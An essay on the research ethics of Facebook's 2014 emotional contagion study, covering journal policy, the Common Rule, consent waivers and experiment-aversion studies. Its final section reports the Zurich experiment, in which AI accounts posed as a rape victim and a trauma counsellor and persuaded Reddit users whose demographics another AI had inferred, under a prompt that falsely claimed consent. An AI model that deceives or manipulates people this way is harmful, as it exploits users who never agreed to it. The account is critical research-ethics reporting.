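Verma defended the decision to publish, writing that the editors considered it appropriate given the information they had. The authors had told PNAS that Cornell's board placed the project outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes, and Cornell had since confirmed this. Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, and the rule did not stop the academics from using data the company had collected.

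Some news coverage made the notice sound more favourable to Facebook than it was. *Science journal says Facebook experiment 'a concern'* (2014), for example, makes PNAS appear to endorse the authors' claim that accepting the Data Use Policy amounted to informed consent, although Verma had only quoted it.

The defence fits badly with the journal's own rules. Under PNAS policy, research on people "must have been approved by the author's institutional review board", and the paper had to name the board. A decision that a project lies outside a board's responsibility is not an approval, and the paper does not name a board. Verma also confirmed that PNAS policy was to follow the Common Rule. That policy applied to papers the journal published, so Facebook's legal freedom to ignore the rule does little to support the defence. Retraction Watch, a site that follows corrections to the scientific record,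 found the notice "a bit difficult to parse" for much the same reason.

The journal's ethics review requirement is hard to apply to an author whose employer has no institutional review board (IRB), but Facebook could have hired one. An employee of a commercial IRB pointed out in a Retraction Watch comment that such companies will review anyone's study for a fee.

Grimmelmann and Henry told PNAS that only a retraction would be adequate. Verma did not explain why he chose a milder step, but he did not question the data or findings, and he treated the authors' account of the Cornell decision as accurate. The Washington Post reported that the journal did not plan to investigate further, according to the source list in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014).

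Fiske later wrote a PNAS editorial with Robert Hauser, *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*. It summarised a National Research Council panel's advice on large datasets. Fiske had chaired the panel, which was considering changes to the Common Rule that the government had proposed in 2011. Among other things, the panel opposed using the American health privacy law as the standard for research data, because the law imposes unnecessary constraints and doesn't guarantee anonymity.

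The panel also supported a new category of "excused" research, which Fiske describes in her column. Researchers would register a low-risk study with their board and could begin a week later. The category would include work on existing data and familiar, harmless interventions, but interventions would still need the subjects' consent. Facebook's experiment would not have qualified for that reason, although a later analysis of its data might have. The proposal would have made the dispute over Cornell's role more important, because whether Cornell's work qualified could have depended on whether its researchers had helped to create the data or had only analysed them.

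### The argument from Maryland law

In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Henry wrote to Maryland's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, arguing that a state law, House Bill 917, extends the Common Rule to "all research conducted in Maryland", whoever pays for it. If so, Facebook needed informed consent and an IRB's approval for any part of the experiment that took place in the state. They made the same accusation against the dating site OkCupid, which had told some poorly matched users that they were compatible. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal*.

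Facebook's associate general counsel for privacy, Edward Palmieri, had repeatedly called the company's work "research" in a letter to the two professors, and Grimmelmann treated this as an admission. Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* that calling a study "research" does not make it research under the legal definition. He argued that Facebook wanted to improve its service and was not seeking generalizable knowledge. He added that Grimmelmann's reading would require an ethics board for a website that tried out two headlines or a company that ran a cola taste test.

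Masnick is right about the word, but his other points conflict. If the definition excludes research to improve a product, it also excludes the headlines and the taste test, so Grimmelmann's reading does not have the absurd results Masnick feared. His objection also fits Facebook's experiment poorly, because its authors presented it as evidence about how emotions spread among people. The objection is stronger for OkCupid, which was testing its own matching system.

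It is also unclear whether a company in California conducts research "in Maryland" when some of the users live there. Gansler does not appear to have taken any public action, so the argument remains untested.

### Facebook's own review

Facebook had no review board of its own when the experiment ran. Andrew Ledvina, a former member of its data science team, said nobody scrutinised the decision to run an experiment for internal purposes. Researchers dealt with the legal and public relations staff only when they wanted to publish. He said the team could run almost any test "so long as it didn't annoy users".

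By mid-2014 the company said it had a stricter system, in which a panel drawn from 50 internal experts in fields such as privacy and data security reviewed research that went beyond routine product testing. In October, Schroepfer announced extra review by a wider and more senior group inside the company. Luckerson (2014) called the announcement a "mea culpa" in *Facebook Changing Research Methods After Controversial Mood Study*. The extra review would cover research on personal matters such as emotions, studies of groups such as minors, and work with academics.

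In July, Grimmelmann and Henry had asked the FTC to require reviewers who included ethicists and representatives of Facebook's users, and who could reject a project without being overruled by management. Schroepfer's group, which consisted of Facebook's own employees, fell well short of this.

Michelle Meyer, in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, welcomed the company's promise to keep publishing research but thought she could not judge the new review system from the announcement. Facebook had not said whether the reviewers were trained in research ethics, when they could waive consent, or whether researchers could appeal an arbitrary refusal. She was most alarmed by the suggestion that Facebook should use non-experimental methods more, because experiments are the best way to find out what causes what and are not always riskier than other methods.

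She also saw no reason why working with an academic should trigger extra review. The risk to users is the same whether or not a professor is involved, and a company could avoid the extra review by running the experiment alone.

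## Whether a board could have approved it without full consent

Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive informed consent entirely, or alter it by letting researchers leave out some of the required information. So a board that reviewed Facebook's experiment beforehand might still have approved it, even though the users had not given informed consent.

### The four conditions

In 2012, section 46.116(d) of the rule allowed a waiver or alteration if a board found that:

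1. the study posed no more than minimal risk to its subjects;
2. the waiver or alteration would not harm their rights or welfare;
3. researchers could not practicably do the study without it;
4. subjects would receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

These conditions are now in section 46.116(f), in nearly the same words. A revision published in 2017 added a fifth, that a study may use identifiable private information only if the research would be impracticable without the identifying details. The revision also requires boards that alter consent, rather than waive it, to keep certain basics, such as giving people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part.

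In June 2014, Michelle Meyer applied the four original conditions to Facebook's experiment and concluded that a board could probably have altered consent but not waived it entirely. Facebook would have had to tell participants something about this particular study, let them decline, and debrief them afterwards, but it could have withheld exactly what it planned to do and why. Her conclusion is narrower than the claim in her post's title, that a board could have approved "the Facebook experiment", because the experiment Facebook ran had no notice, no way to decline and no debriefing. Under the current rule, even the altered consent she described would be harder to approve, because a reasonable person would arguably want to know that researchers planned to hide friends' posts according to their emotional content.

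Her argument on the second condition, about rights and welfare, has a flaw. She reasons that Facebook had already limited users' rights by making them agree to the use of their information for "research", but its policy did not yet contain that word. She also makes the better argument that Facebook never promised to show people their friends' posts in any particular way. If so, hiding some posts violated no right. Whether it harmed users' welfare depends on how risky the experiment was.

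### Whether the risk was minimal

Under the Common Rule, a risk is minimal if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life. Meyer thought a board could have found that Facebook's experiment met this standard, because Facebook changed its users' feeds all the time. She added that many others try to manipulate people's emotions, such as charities whose advertisements about animal cruelty upset her. She admitted that the experiment was hard to compare with Facebook's other changes, since the company did not disclose most of them or their effects.

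Meyer herself raised the objection that this reasoning lets common business practices lower the standard for research, so that the more companies manipulate people, the more researchers may do to them. She thought the objection had some merit. But she also thought a stricter standard would have a perverse result, because Facebook could go on changing feeds as it liked and would face obstacles only when someone tried to study the effects and publish the findings.

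The objection is weaker than it looks, because the definition compares amounts of risk. A board can accept that a gloomy feed is an ordinary risk without approving of anything Facebook does. Friends have bad weeks, so most users will sometimes see few cheerful posts even if nobody interferes. However, for some users in the experiment, each positive post had a 90% chance of being left out each time they viewed their feed, which rarely happens by accident.

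The case for minimal risk is weakest for users who were already depressed. Kramer and colleagues did not report screening anyone out. If one in 20 of the roughly 155,000 people who were shown fewer positive posts was depressed, nearly 8,000 depressed people were in that group. A board could not have relied on the tiny average effect the study found, because boards have to judge risks before a study begins.

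At the time, researchers disagreed about whether friends' gloom or friends' good news was harmful, but on either theory one of the two treatment groups was at risk. People who were shown fewer positive posts should have felt worse if gloom is contagious, and people who were shown fewer negative posts should have felt worse if good news hurts, because good news then made up more of what they saw.

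A board could have addressed much of the risk without stopping the study. It could have excluded minors, capped the share of posts removed, and required a small trial first. A finding of minimal risk would have been reasonable with those safeguards but is doubtful without them.

### Whether asking was impracticable

Meyer argued that Facebook could not have told people the study's purpose and specific risks without biasing the results. That argument does not rule out asking people to take part while withholding those details.

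Later researchers have run similar experiments on people who agreed to take part. Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X. A study by Mateusz Stalinski and colleagues, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, was even closer to Facebook's design. Volunteers installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and their own posts became less toxic.

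These experiments show that a study can get consent and still produce a useful result, but they don't show that volunteers could have replaced Facebook's 689,003 users. Facebook's largest effects on emotional words were d = 0.02, and a study needs about 39,000 people in each group it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A study of 1,256 people split into two equal groups could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.16 or larger, eight times the size of Facebook's.

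Facebook could have recruited far more people than an outside researcher can. It would have needed about 157,000 volunteers for two experiments with two groups each. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the 2020 deactivation experiments ended up in them, but those participants had to give up a social network for weeks. Facebook's study was much milder, and even if only 1% had agreed to it, inviting 16 million people, or 2% of users at the time, would have been enough. Getting consent was possible, though it would have taken a lot of effort and the volunteers might have differed from other users. Meyer's compromise of a short notice and a chance to decline would have taken less effort and probably lost fewer people.

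Researchers may soon depend less on companies for such experiments. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and moderation tools and test them on a live service. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a working example, a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers and displays information about consent in its first posts. The drawbacks are that its users may be unusual and that researchers must first build something people want to use. These tools did not exist in 2012, but Facebook could have put a notice at the top of its own feed without them.

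### The A/B illusion

Facebook could have permanently hidden emotional posts from all its users without testing the effects or needing an ethics board's approval. Several of the study's defenders asked why a one-week randomised test should be worse.

In July 2014, Meyer, the philosopher Alex John London and their co-authors published "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground", a comment in *Nature* on behalf of 27 other ethicists. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014), they argued that it was overblown to call the study an egregious breach of research ethics. But they also thought the researchers should have sought an IRB's review voluntarily and debriefed the users. London himself thought explicit consent would have been better but was not necessary, since Facebook had stayed within what users could reasonably expect. Many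 users did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds at all, so it is hard to see how they could have expected what it did in the study.

Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris extended the argument in a 2015 *New York Times* op-ed. They imagined a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them how much their colleagues of the same age were saving. If it is acceptable for her to send the letter to everyone on a hunch, or to no one, they argued, it cannot be outrageous to send it to a random half and find out whether it helps. They called the opposite feeling the "A/B illusion", the mistake of seeing an experiment as risky and high-handed while overlooking the same faults in an untested policy.

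In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer answered critics who had quickly responded to the op-ed. Grimmelmann worried that it excused companies from ethics review and from debriefing. Meyer said that it did not, and that people who run studies without consent should have others check the risks first. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that some companies experiment to extract more money from their customers, so the fact that some tests are fine does not make all of them fine. Meyer agreed that the argument covered only low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people exposed to it, and only where asking for their consent would spoil the results.

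She also conceded that an untested practice may itself be wrong. If Facebook configured News Feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it, and a randomised test would not make it acceptable. This concession is important because many people who objected to the experiment also objected to the filter, so they did not accept Facebook's routine filtering as a defence of the experiment.

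The retirement example is also a poor analogy for Facebook's experiment. The executive is choosing between two letters, and she might reasonably send either one to everyone. There is no sign that Facebook was considering hiding most cheerful posts from everyone, and users would hardly have accepted that. Meyer's best reply is that the experiment was meant to test the existing feed. Earlier studies had conflicting findings about whether News Feed made people unhappy, and she thought it would have been irresponsible for Facebook to ignore them. That is a good reason to run some experiment, but not to keep it from users afterwards.

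### Do people dislike experiments as such?

The A/B illusion is partly a claim about psychology, and Meyer, Chabris and colleagues tested it in a 2019 PNAS paper with 16 studies and 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Each participant read that the director either put the reminder on badges, put it on posters, or tried both at random to see which worked better. People rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy. The result was the same for a doctor choosing between two drugs, even though, as Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) points out, respondents had no reason to prefer Drug A to Drug B.

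Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a problem with comparing ratings of an experiment to ratings of each policy alone. If 5% of people object to giving teachers bonuses and a different 5% object to giving them extra vacation days, 10% will object to an experiment that compares the two, even if nobody minds experiments. A fair comparison would use the policy each person likes less. Participants in the 2019 studies had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated ratings of the less-liked policy by pairing ratings from different people. Across the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

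They did not reanalyse the hospital and drug scenarios, which they thought were badly designed. In the hospital scenario, only the version with an experiment revealed that the director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from some patients for no stated reason. In the drug scenario, only the doctor who experimented seemed unsure how to treat people, and he might have been running an illegal trial.

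The same three researchers had reached a similar conclusion from six studies of their own. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) found that when people accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly.

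*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) showed 1,955 people both policies and the experiment together. The table gives their average ratings from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. The last column gives the share of people who called the experiment inappropriate but neither policy.

| Scenario | People | Each person's less-liked policy | Experiment | Objected only to the experiment |
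|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 301 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 301 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 451 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Employee retirement plans | 448 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 454 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower than even the policy they liked less. Complaints about the hospital and drug scenarios cannot explain this, since it also happened with genetic testing and retirement plans. Overall, 44% of participants ranked the experiment worst of the three options, but 37% ranked it best.

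Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the original finding but concluded from six modified versions that it was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, questioned that conclusion because the modified versions changed the scenarios in several ways. The safest reading is that a sizeable minority of people dislike some experiments even when they accept every treatment being tested.

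That minority probably does not account for the anger at Facebook. Dietvorst and colleagues thought people objected to what the company had done to its users, and Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey supports this view. Opposition fell sharply when the survey described Facebook as adding positive posts instead of removing posts, though both versions described an experiment. If the A/B illusion were the main cause of the anger, changing the description should have made little difference.

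### A study that an ethics committee had seen

A study can cause an outcry even when an ethics committee has been involved. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their draft paper, reports that they commented on 1,061 posts and could analyse 478 of them. Depending on how the system produced the comments, between 9% and 18% of them earned the forum's mark for changing somebody's mind, compared with 3% of human comments.

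The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025 and told members in April. They reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another AI system had inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. One prompt to that system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

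The draft states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university described something weaker. It told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators said that the researchers had later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university also said the lead researcher had left before the study began.

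The researchers defended themselves much as Facebook's defenders had. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that paid volunteers may not behave naturally when they know researchers are observing them. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids experimenting on people without their consent, but it cannot show whether a live argument changes a participant's mind.

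Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, who had studied the reaction to Facebook's experiment, calling the Zurich study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". It seems clearly worse than Facebook's. Facebook hid real posts by users' friends, whereas the Zurich researchers made up people and their traumas, in a community whose rules forbade it. However, the Zurich researchers told the moderators within weeks of finishing, while Facebook's users learned about the experiment on them from the news.

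The two cases raise the same difficulty about minimal risk. The university told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. The bioethicist Samia Hurst disagreed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said the fake trauma therapist probably ruled out a low-risk classification, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Her criteria for waiving consent resemble the Common Rule's, but she would also have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have foreseen the invented identities had she reviewed the plan beforehand.

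The university formally warned the principal investigator and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The researchers apologised, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Two months before the Zurich study became public, *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (Straub and Burton, 2025) proposed involving users much earlier. Randomly selected juries of users would be paid to consider planned experiments with the help of independent facilitators. Small groups would try out a treatment first and report whether it felt intrusive or unfair, and researchers would agree in advance on when to stop. A jury could have told a board whether users regarded hidden posts as an ordinary part of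 Facebook, which Meyer and London had to guess. But Straub and Burton would let researchers skip the process, even though the Zurich researchers ignored good advice they already had, and the ethics board would still make the final decision.
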